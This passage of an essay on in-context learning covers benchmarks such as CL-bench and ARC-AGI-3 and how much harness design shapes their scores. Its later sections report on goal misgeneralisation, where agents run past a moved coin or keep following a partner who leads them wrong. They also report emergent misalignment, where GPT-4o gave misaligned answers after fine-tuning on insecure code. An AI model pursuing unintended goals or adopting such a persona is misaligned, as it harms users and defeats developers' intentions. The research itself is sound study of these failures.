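But the grammar book may have mattered less than it seemed. Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. An ordinary translation model, fine-tuned on the translated sentences, did about as well as a language model with the book. The language model did learn Kalamang words it could not have known before, but it learned them from pairs of sentences, a kind of evidence very familiar from training on text. There was little sign that it could learn a language by studying its rules.

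### Made-up laws and altered manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test models on new material other than languages. Its 500 long documents contain the knowledge needed for 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the content, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real content and used material so specialised or recent that models were unlikely to know it. Preparing one document with its tasks took about 20 hours. The prompts average 10,400 tokens, and about half of the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

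Without the documents, a model solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks, so it could not have relied on recalling the answers. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average. The best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

Later scores are only slightly higher. Tencent's own comparison from July 2026 included Claude Opus 4.8 and Tencent's Hy3, according to *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. *Learning to Learn from Context*, which appeared in September, added Kimi K3 and Hy4-preview. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) reported that the best result so far was 28.1 per cent, which GPT-5.1 reached with an added procedure where the model first writes out what the document requires, then looks for faults in its answer and repairs them.

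| Model | Reported in 2026 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | February | 23.7% |
| Hy3 | July | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 24.8% |
| Kimi K3 | September | 27.0% |
| Hy4-preview | September | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with the added procedure | October | 28.1% |

None of these figures comes from the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they may well understate what current systems can do.

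The scoring is also strict. Another model checks each answer against a list of requirements, about 17 on average, and an answer that misses any of them fails. If a model met each of 17 requirements 92 per cent of the time, and its misses were independent, it would meet all of them on 24 per cent of tasks. Real misses probably cluster, so the actual rate may not be 92 per cent, but a model that scores 24 per cent could still have learned most of what a document contains.

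The requirements seem fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the 17,502 items it examined to the task or the document, and found only 70 that could not be derived from them. Most of the items were stated outright. But twelve existing methods for helping models use long documents brought little improvement.

Models made many errors because they ignored the document. A model that reads an altered manual may fall back on what it knows about ordinary ones. Flipped labels create the same conflict between prior knowledge and evidence in the context. Training can reduce these errors. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 4,179 solutions in which a stronger model first extracted the relevant rules from a document and then applied them. The small models solved more CL-bench tasks and ignored the document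 less often.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a larger gain from a similar approach. Its researchers changed the names, numbers and order in 3,515 public documents, so that a model that remembered the originals would get the answers wrong. They kept only questions that a stronger model could answer with the altered document but not without it. They then trained a model with 35 billion weights on 9,625 such examples, having it imitate solutions from a model with 2.4 trillion weights. The smaller model's score on CL-bench rose from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 24.6 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for the larger model.

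So a good part of the early shortfall was a habit that a little training could correct. It is harder to say how general the new habit is. The training documents covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas, so the improvement there was partly in subjects the model had trained on. The first stage of training also raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring each rule from a few examples, from 47.4 to 63.8 per cent. This gain suggests that the habit transfers much more widely, but the model was imitating a stronger model's reasoning and may instead have become better at reasoning in general. Most of the gain on the puzzles disappeared after reinforcement learning.

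CL-bench also combines tests of two different abilities. Three of its four categories mainly require a model to apply rules or facts given in the document. The fourth requires it to discover patterns in data or work out how a simulated system behaves, and the ten original models solved only 11.8 per cent of those tasks. Applying a stated rule uses a familiar procedure on new content, so finding the rule is closer to what Kirsch and colleagues meant by learning to learn.

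### Structure that a model encodes but does not use

A model can work out a pattern from its prompt and still be unable to do anything with it. Suppose that five unrelated words stand in a hidden row:

sofa – river – clock – lemon – flag

The prompt shows many pairs of neighbours from the row, such as "lemon clock" and "sofa river", but never the whole row. It then gives examples of a rule, sofa → clock and river → lemon, and the model has to say which word goes with "clock". The rule matches each word with the one two places further along the row, so the answer is "flag". The model can find it only by piecing the row together from the pairs.

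In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on rows and square grids of 16 or 25 words. They first looked at the activations of four models with 4 to 27 billion weights. As the prompt grew longer, the words took on new meanings that came only from the prompt. The models' representations of the words generally came to match the hidden layout, with neighbours close together and distant words further apart.

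The models reliably chose a valid next word when they continued a sequence of neighbours directly. They struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although only a few formatting tokens separated the two. The layout was equally clear in their activations in both cases.

They also did poorly on the hidden rules. On a 4-by-4 grid they scored about 40 per cent, even when the rule moved only one step. Choosing a neighbour already seen in the prompt would score 33 per cent on that rule. When the prompt included the position of every word, some models exceeded 75 per cent. Those models could therefore infer the rule from the examples but could not apply it to a layout they had worked out for themselves.

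Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models did better, but still not well. Some had fair success with rows, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly when the prompt gave the positions. Written reasoning was not always the cause of success. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved considerably.

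These models date from 2025, so the exact scores are probably out of date. The more lasting lesson is that finding a new structure in a model's activations, like finding a task vector, does not show that the model can use it for another purpose. In the terms of Lampinen and colleagues, the models had learned something new but could not apply it flexibly.

### Learning or selecting?

Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) argues that in-context learning is learning by a standard mathematical definition, under which a model has learned if it predicts better after seeing examples. But de Wynter questions how far this learning extends. In a large set of experiments on artificial tasks, accuracy rose with more examples, but it varied a good deal between formally similar tasks and often fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples. Accuracy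 was especially sensitive to such changes when prompts asked for written reasoning. De Wynter argues that a robust general learner should not behave like this, so the models are probably picking up regularities in the prompt that happen to work.

A more specific sceptical view is that models choose among procedures they already have. In 2023, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers on mixtures of function families. The networks identified the right family from examples nearly as well as possible, but failed in various ways on functions outside the mixture, including some that blended two of the training families.

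Qixun Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Their transformers treated an unfamiliar function roughly as if they were fitting the closest function of a kind they had trained on. For example, a network trained only on straight lines might be given the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on the curve y = x². If it behaved the same way, it would roughly follow the best-fitting straight line, y = 4x − 3.33. That line gives 12.7 instead of 16 at x = 4, and 36.7 instead of 100 at x = 10. Its predictions near the examples are much better than guesses, so anyone who tested the network only there could easily conclude that it had learned the curve.

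The same group argued that success with meaningless labels is poor evidence of learning new tasks. In their experiments, models could use unseen labels only when the underlying task had not changed. This is consistent with the worry that a model labelling film reviews only needs new names for categories it already has.

These arguments are weaker for larger models, but they still apply. The networks in the function experiments had only a handful of families to choose from, and larger models are clearly better at following flipped labels and symbols. Longer prompts also help. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples, where earlier studies had used a few dozen at most. With enough examples, the model did nearly as well with flipped or meaningless labels as with ordinary ones, and it learned some artificial functions of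 long lists of numbers. So when a few examples fail to overturn a model's habit, the reason is often too little evidence rather than an inability to learn, as with the coin predictor, whose ability became clear only after a hundred flips.

### New tasks from familiar parts

The best reply to the sceptics is that models do rely on procedures from training, but can combine them to do tasks they weren't trained on. The code that shifts letters three places along a shuffled alphabet is almost certainly new to any model, but using it only requires finding an item in a list, counting three places and reading off the result. A model that can do all three can use the code, provided it identifies which steps to take. Written reasoning helps because it puts each intermediate result in the context, where the next step can use it.

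The errors that Tong and colleagues add up over the steps of a plan can also grow on the way, because later steps can enlarge earlier errors. With three steps, the standard bound is

total error ≤ e₁ × a₂ × a₃ + e₂ × a₃ + e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors that the steps introduce, and a₂ and a₃ are the most by which the second and third steps can multiply an error they receive. If every step introduces an error of 0.01 and can double what it receives, the total can reach 0.07, more than half of which comes from the first step. This is a good reason to check intermediate results.

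A model can have the parts of a task and still be unable to combine them. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained failed on a new pair of familiar operations, even though they wrote out the intermediate word. A learner also has to find the plan. A prompt that states the rules often more or less gives the plan, but the model has to infer it when the prompt contains only data or examples. The models tested on CL-bench did worst on tasks that required this inference.

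Selecting among trained procedures can be a way of learning a new task. A model that could select small enough steps and arrange them in any order could learn almost anything, just as a person can follow an unfamiliar recipe without learning a new way to chop or stir. The evidence suggests that language models can do a fair amount of this, more reliably from instructions than from observations.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

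Developers can also teach a model something new by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and other researchers at Google DeepMind compared this with learning from context. They made up facts, often with nonsense words so that the model could not already know them, and either fine-tuned a Gemini model on them or put all of them in its prompt. Then they asked the model questions that required a simple inference.

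The model usually inferred more from facts in its prompt than from facts it was fine-tuned on. One test was reversal, such as answering "What is Veldria's capital?" after seeing "Sorn is the capital of Veldria." On one set of these questions, the model was nearly always right when the facts were in its prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Prompting also worked better for some simple deductions, such as concluding that glims are blue from "all glims are torps" and "all torps are blue." However, fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger and more coherent body of knowledge.

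A plausible reason is that a model with the facts in its prompt can process them together with the question, so the order of the names matters little. After fine-tuning, it has to retrieve the fact from its weights, and training may have made "Veldria" easy to recall from "Sorn" but not the reverse. In line with this explanation, the researchers greatly improved the fine-tuned model's performance by having the model draw inferences from the facts while these were in its prompt, then adding the inferences to the fine-tuning data.

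This result is the opposite of what Min's definition of learning might suggest. If only changes to the weights count as learning, the fine-tuned model has learned the fact and the model with the fact in its prompt has not, yet the second model can infer more from it. That advantage lasts only while the fact remains in the prompt, and the inferences are familiar ones. These models were also given the facts in plain sentences, whereas the models in the grid experiments had to work out the layout from a long sequence of words and then could hardly use it.

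## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The games used to test ORBIT were well-known puzzles that the model had surely read about. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to avoid this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games released in March 2026 in which players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The design is based on a definition of intelligence that the foundation's co-founder François Chollet proposed in 2019.

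### Skill, and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. He objects to measuring only skill, which is the output of this process, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. A program may therefore play chess well and be able to do nothing else, even though a person must use general abilities to learn the game.

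Suppose two systems each win 60 per cent of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. Both would get the same score on a test of skill. The first would rank far higher under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but only if both started with the same knowledge. If the first system came with a strategy guide, its fast start may be weak evidence of how well it learns.

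Unlike the two axes of Kirsch and colleagues, Chollet's definition takes account of how much training a system needed. Chollet also wants the tasks to be new to both the system and its developers, since developers who know the test can solve it themselves and build in the answer. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts efficiency as one manifestation of it.

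Chollet's first test was ARC-AGI-1, whose visual puzzles each show a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. Both are now close to solved. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first and 95.8 per cent on the second.

### What a player has to find out

Both of those tests supply the evidence at the start, but players in ARC-AGI-3 have to produce it by acting (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). They see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which doesn't change until they act. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

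An invented game in this style shows what they have to work out. Its first level has a blue square, two grey blocks, two hollow outlines and a green bar along the bottom.

1. The player presses a key. The blue square moves up and the green bar gets shorter, so the player probably controls the square and has a limited number of moves.
2. The square runs into a grey block, which slides away until it hits a wall. Perhaps the square pushes blocks, or perhaps any block next to it moves. Stopping beside the other block without pushing it would decide between the two.
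3. The outlines are the same size as the blocks, so the player guesses that the blocks belong there. Filling one outline changes nothing else, but filling the second ends the level.
4. The next level has a red outline and a yellow cell. A grey block no longer counts in the red outline, and the player discovers that blocks turn red when they slide over the yellow cell. Winning now requires this rule and the earlier ones together.

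Each experiment in an unfamiliar game uses up an action, just as trying an unknown lever uses up a pull. The bandit agent's problem was much easier, though, because it had already learned in training what the levers did and that the aim was to get payouts.

The real games also start with an easy level, and later levels are harder because they combine what the player has learned. In ls20, one of the public games, players have three lives, and random moves would win the first level once in 355 attempts.

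The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed.

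The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with roughly the median number among people who completed it on their first attempt:

level score = (people's actions / agent's actions)²

An agent scores 25 per cent on a level if it needs 20 actions where people needed 10, and 1 per cent if it needs 100. It can score slightly above 100 per cent on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. An agent would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 per cent, on a five-level game if it matched people on the first three levels, needed twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth.

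A score of 100 per cent is therefore higher than the average person's. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored about 48 per cent on the public games.

### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

The best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to 7.78 per cent in early July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent and solved five games that no model had solved before. It translated some of the games into algebraic notation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

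In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes that the model saves, and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels.

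The foundation published its latest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
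| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October to December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November to December | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November to December | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize does not say which harness was used when Fable 5.2 scored 97.7 per cent. It was presumably an adapter, since the model scored much lower with the standard harness.

With the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is a very large improvement for two months. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent. That makes the improvement in the model look larger than it was, because the two scores come from different tests, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

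### Why memory matters so much

OpenAI had looked into Sol's low score in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

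It also lost the moves themselves, because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 frames reach that limit. People needed about 50 actions for one of the later levels of the game vc33, so an agent could easily lose the start of a level before reaching its end.

When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

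We should expect this of inner learning, which lasts only as long as the activations and visible history that carry it. Working out a game's rules again from a list of frames takes far more reasoning than counting a slot machine's payouts again, and the model may not reach the same conclusion each time. Memory also mattered more than the number of weights in the small networks that learned to label scrambled digits.

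Astra's results at different settings support this explanation. With the standard harness, its score fell from 62.7 to 38.6 per cent when ARC Prize reduced its reasoning effort from maximum to medium. With the adapter, it scored 98.6 per cent at maximum and 98.4 per cent at medium. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, according to Constantin. A model that can build on its earlier conclusions needs to do much less thinking at each step.

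### A model, or a model with its harness

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report that Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, although they used more reasoning effort to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score. With the same weights, Sol therefore scored 13, 38 or 95 per cent on the same games, depending on the harness.

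Some of that improvement may come from the people who designed the harness. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses based on three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored zero with or without it. The foundation concludes that such a harness mainly measures its designers' intelligence.

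That objection is much weaker against preserved reasoning, which contains no information about the games and is a normal part of OpenAI's own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a fair way to compare models without provider-specific settings. But a standard setup can also favour some models. ARC Prize's partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which may be why Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard setup but not when each uses its preferred setup.

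The adapter score seems the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the standard harness removes much of what the model has learned. Predicting what a deployed system will do requires considering the model together with the harness it will use, because a developer can move the system a long way along the range without changing the model's weights.

Even a fairly small system can score well if it keeps good records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for the foundation's competition that ran on one graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its hypotheses about a game with short series of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Frieder attributes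 the result to many complementary choices. Because the whole system was built for this competition, the result shows the value of careful preparation more than the ability of the underlying model alone.

### Is this learning to learn?

There is a strong case that the models learn the rules of these games as they play. They start without the rules or the goal, their weights stay fixed, and they do better than most people at games that their developers have not seen. They also have to discover rules rather than apply stated ones, and discovering rules is what models did worst at on CL-bench. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This doesn't look like treating each game as if it were the most similar task from training.

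The designers built the games only from what Chollet considers innate human knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another. Astra probably only has to identify which of these familiar concepts a game contains and how they fit together. The same is true of human players, and someone who works out an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts has learned something new. But success at these games is little evidence about tasks that require a new concept. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

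The more serious worry is that later models may have trained on similar games. The foundation thinks that something like this happened with its earlier tests. A model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Developers could generate imitations of the 25 public games in much the same way, and we can't determine from the published scores whether they did.

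A player who has practised on a thousand similar games still has to find out the rules of the next one, so such training would not reduce the games to memorised tasks. It would make Astra more like AdA, which practised on a very large family of tasks and then learned new ones from that family quickly. Whether this counts as learning to learn depends on whether the hidden games differ significantly from the practice games, which nobody can judge without seeing both.

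By Chollet's definition, prior experience would count against the models even if they had never seen a similar game. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes within a game, but not what the player learned beforehand. A language model starts with knowledge from much of the web, including a great deal about video games and programming, while a person has only one lifetime's experience. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test of this kind should not be used for systems that start with more knowledge than it assumes. Thinking time does not affect the score either. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Astra's record is therefore very good evidence that it can learn new games from few actions, but not that it learns as efficiently as people do overall. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, had already told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't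 Reached AGI*, that a perfect score would not amount to general intelligence.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Models that master these games can still get very easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

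The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, did best with 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

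Rare errors add up under such a rule. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The five best models solved every group when they needed only one success in four tries, so they mostly had the necessary ability but did not use it reliably.

Models probably fail at easy questions less often than the exam suggests, because Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that people would find shocking and built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Still, a model's ability to learn new rules is a poor guide to how reliably it does simple things.

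The contrast is partly due to differences between the two tests. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. ARC-AGI-3 gives models each frame as text, so they don't have to make out objects in a photograph. A player who makes a wrong move in ARC-AGI-3 can also often undo it and still finish the level with a few extra actions.

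## What a system's place on the range implies for unfamiliar inputs

Demski's argument for why a system's place on his spectrum matters has three premises:

1. Training data tightly constrain a system that only locates tasks it already knows.
2. They constrain a system that learns on the fly much less.
3. A capable system with looser constraints has more room to pursue a goal that nobody intended.

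Demski saw no reason to think that systems would stop moving towards the general end, so he came to expect misaligned behaviour of this kind to be fairly common. He found some good news in this, because researchers may have time to work on the problem if it appears while systems are only moderately capable. Rohin Shah thought the argument was reasonable, though the evidence from bandit agents had not impressed him.

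The first two premises rely on the intuition that systems are predictable between their training examples and unpredictable beyond them, which is at best a rough guide. The argument also assumes that what a system can do and what it tries to do vary together, which they may not.

### Four responses to an unfamiliar task

The four classes that Kirsch and colleagues defined lead to different predictions about a task unlike any in training:

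| Class | Expected response | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | Fails from the start and doesn't improve | Seen in small transformers with few training tasks |
| Task identification | Applies the most similar trained task, with growing confidence | Seen in small transformers on simple functions, less clear in language models |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Extends a trained rule at once, even where the rule no longer suits the task | Seen in game-playing agents |
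| Learning to learn | Adapts, if the context contains the information it needs | Seen in small transformers on new datasets and in language models on new games |

Failures of task identification are probably the hardest to notice. A memoriser does badly from the start, but an identifier may do fairly well at first and become more confident as it settles on the wrong task, as the coin predictor did with the 0.6 coin. Telling such a system to ask a person whenever its confidence is low would offer little protection, because its confidence would soon rise.

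The condition on the last prediction matters in practice because a general learner without the right information can look much like a system that cannot learn. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a much poorer learner when the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded its reasoning.

All four predictions are about competence, but Demski was worried about systems that competently do the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this most directly under the name *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

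### Running past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

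An agent could have been heading for the end wall, where the coin used to be, instead of simply moving right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through it and kept moving right.

These agents had no memory, so they could not learn anything during a level. If learning on the fly loosens the constraints of training, training should have constrained these agents very tightly. In one sense it did, since they kept doing what had always worked. But "get the coin" and "go right" had worked equally well in every training level, so the training data did not determine which one an agent would learn. Even if the first premise is true of a system's behaviour, that behaviour may not be what the developers wanted.

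In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it had been in a random place in just 2 per cent of their training levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a simple baseline agent picked up a randomly placed coin 55.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would still have collected it in about 99 per cent of all the training levels, so a difference of about 1 per cent in reward was enough to change what the agents learned.

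A little variety in training is not always enough to teach a system the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in their training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

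Some generality seems necessary for this kind of failure. A system that has memorised one route through a maze gets stuck if its starting point moves. Langosco and colleagues list a varied training environment as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralisation, because without it an agent doesn't acquire abilities that work elsewhere. This partly supports Demski, but the generality that mattered in CoinRun was the ability to handle new levels immediately, not how much an agent learned from its experience during a level.

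### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models raise a different problem for the first premise. Their training data contain so many kinds of behaviour that limiting a model to those kinds may not constrain it much.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

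Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. It was much weaker in models they trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to use in teaching. They suspect the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the flawed code itself.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these experiments don't test what a model can learn from its context. They are still relevant because the effect may be a form of task identification. The model may infer from the examples what kind of character it should be, and then act as that character everywhere.

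*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that a small set of directions in a model's activations, present before fine-tuning, carried the broad misalignment. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

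If this is right, the model is reusing something it had already learned. The training data of a model trained on much of the web includes many villains, so the model can behave very badly without learning anything new.

The explanation is not settled, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes two rival accounts, one based on the intent or context that the data imply and one based on the training process. Researchers have tested the two accounts on different models and data, so the results are hard to compare. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance and 20 per cent on the selected ones.

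It is also unclear how much emergent misalignment has to do with Demski's worry that a system might capably pursue the wrong goal. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful answers as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways.

In these experiments, inputs that resembled the fine-tuning data were more dangerous than unfamiliar ones. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they made the format of a question resemble that data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an attempt to repair a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 10,000 harmless examples. The model then did almost perfectly on the eight standard questions, but it sometimes gave misaligned answers to two of them when its instructions mentioned coding.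 Testing only inputs far from the training data would miss a problem like this.

### A guide that is always wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that, unlike the CoinRun agents, could learn during an episode. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, a partner controlled by the game sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow its partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

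The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always went in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and collecting penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck, which would lower its score much less.

This agent learned its route afresh in each episode, so the second premise is right about the route. But training still determined what the agent treated as evidence. Its partners in training had always been reliable, so it had never needed to treat a penalty as a reason to stop following them.

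A hypothetical calculation shows what more varied training could have changed. Suppose one training partner in 100 was unreliable. The agent receives a penalty on 2 per cent of visits when it follows a reliable partner, because it sometimes slips, and on 90 per cent when it follows an unreliable one. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is unreliable by 45. An ideal learner would put the probability that the partner is unreliable at 31 per cent after one penalty and 95 per cent after two. If training had included no unreliable partners, that probability would stay at zero however many penalties followed.

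The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn when to follow. This would make its learning more general and safer, but Demski's argument implies the opposite.

Examples in a prompt can also leave the goal unclear. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression contained exactly two unknown letters, and in each dialogue the model asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

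All ten examples in Gopher's prompt fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher learned the second, even though the prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. A developer can probably fix this kind of mistake by adding an example with no unknowns, which is much easier than retraining the model. But because the model learns from its prompt, a careless or malicious prompt also has more influence over what it does.

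### Could it learn the right goal?

One reply to the third premise is that a general learner can also learn what people want. A system that understands ordinary language can learn from one sentence that it should collect the coin. The 2023 CoinRun study offers some evidence that further learning can correct a goal. In that study, an agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards, and it learned to go for the coin. However, the method was designed for this kind of problem, and this was only one game.

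Learning from mistakes may also come too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could never recover.

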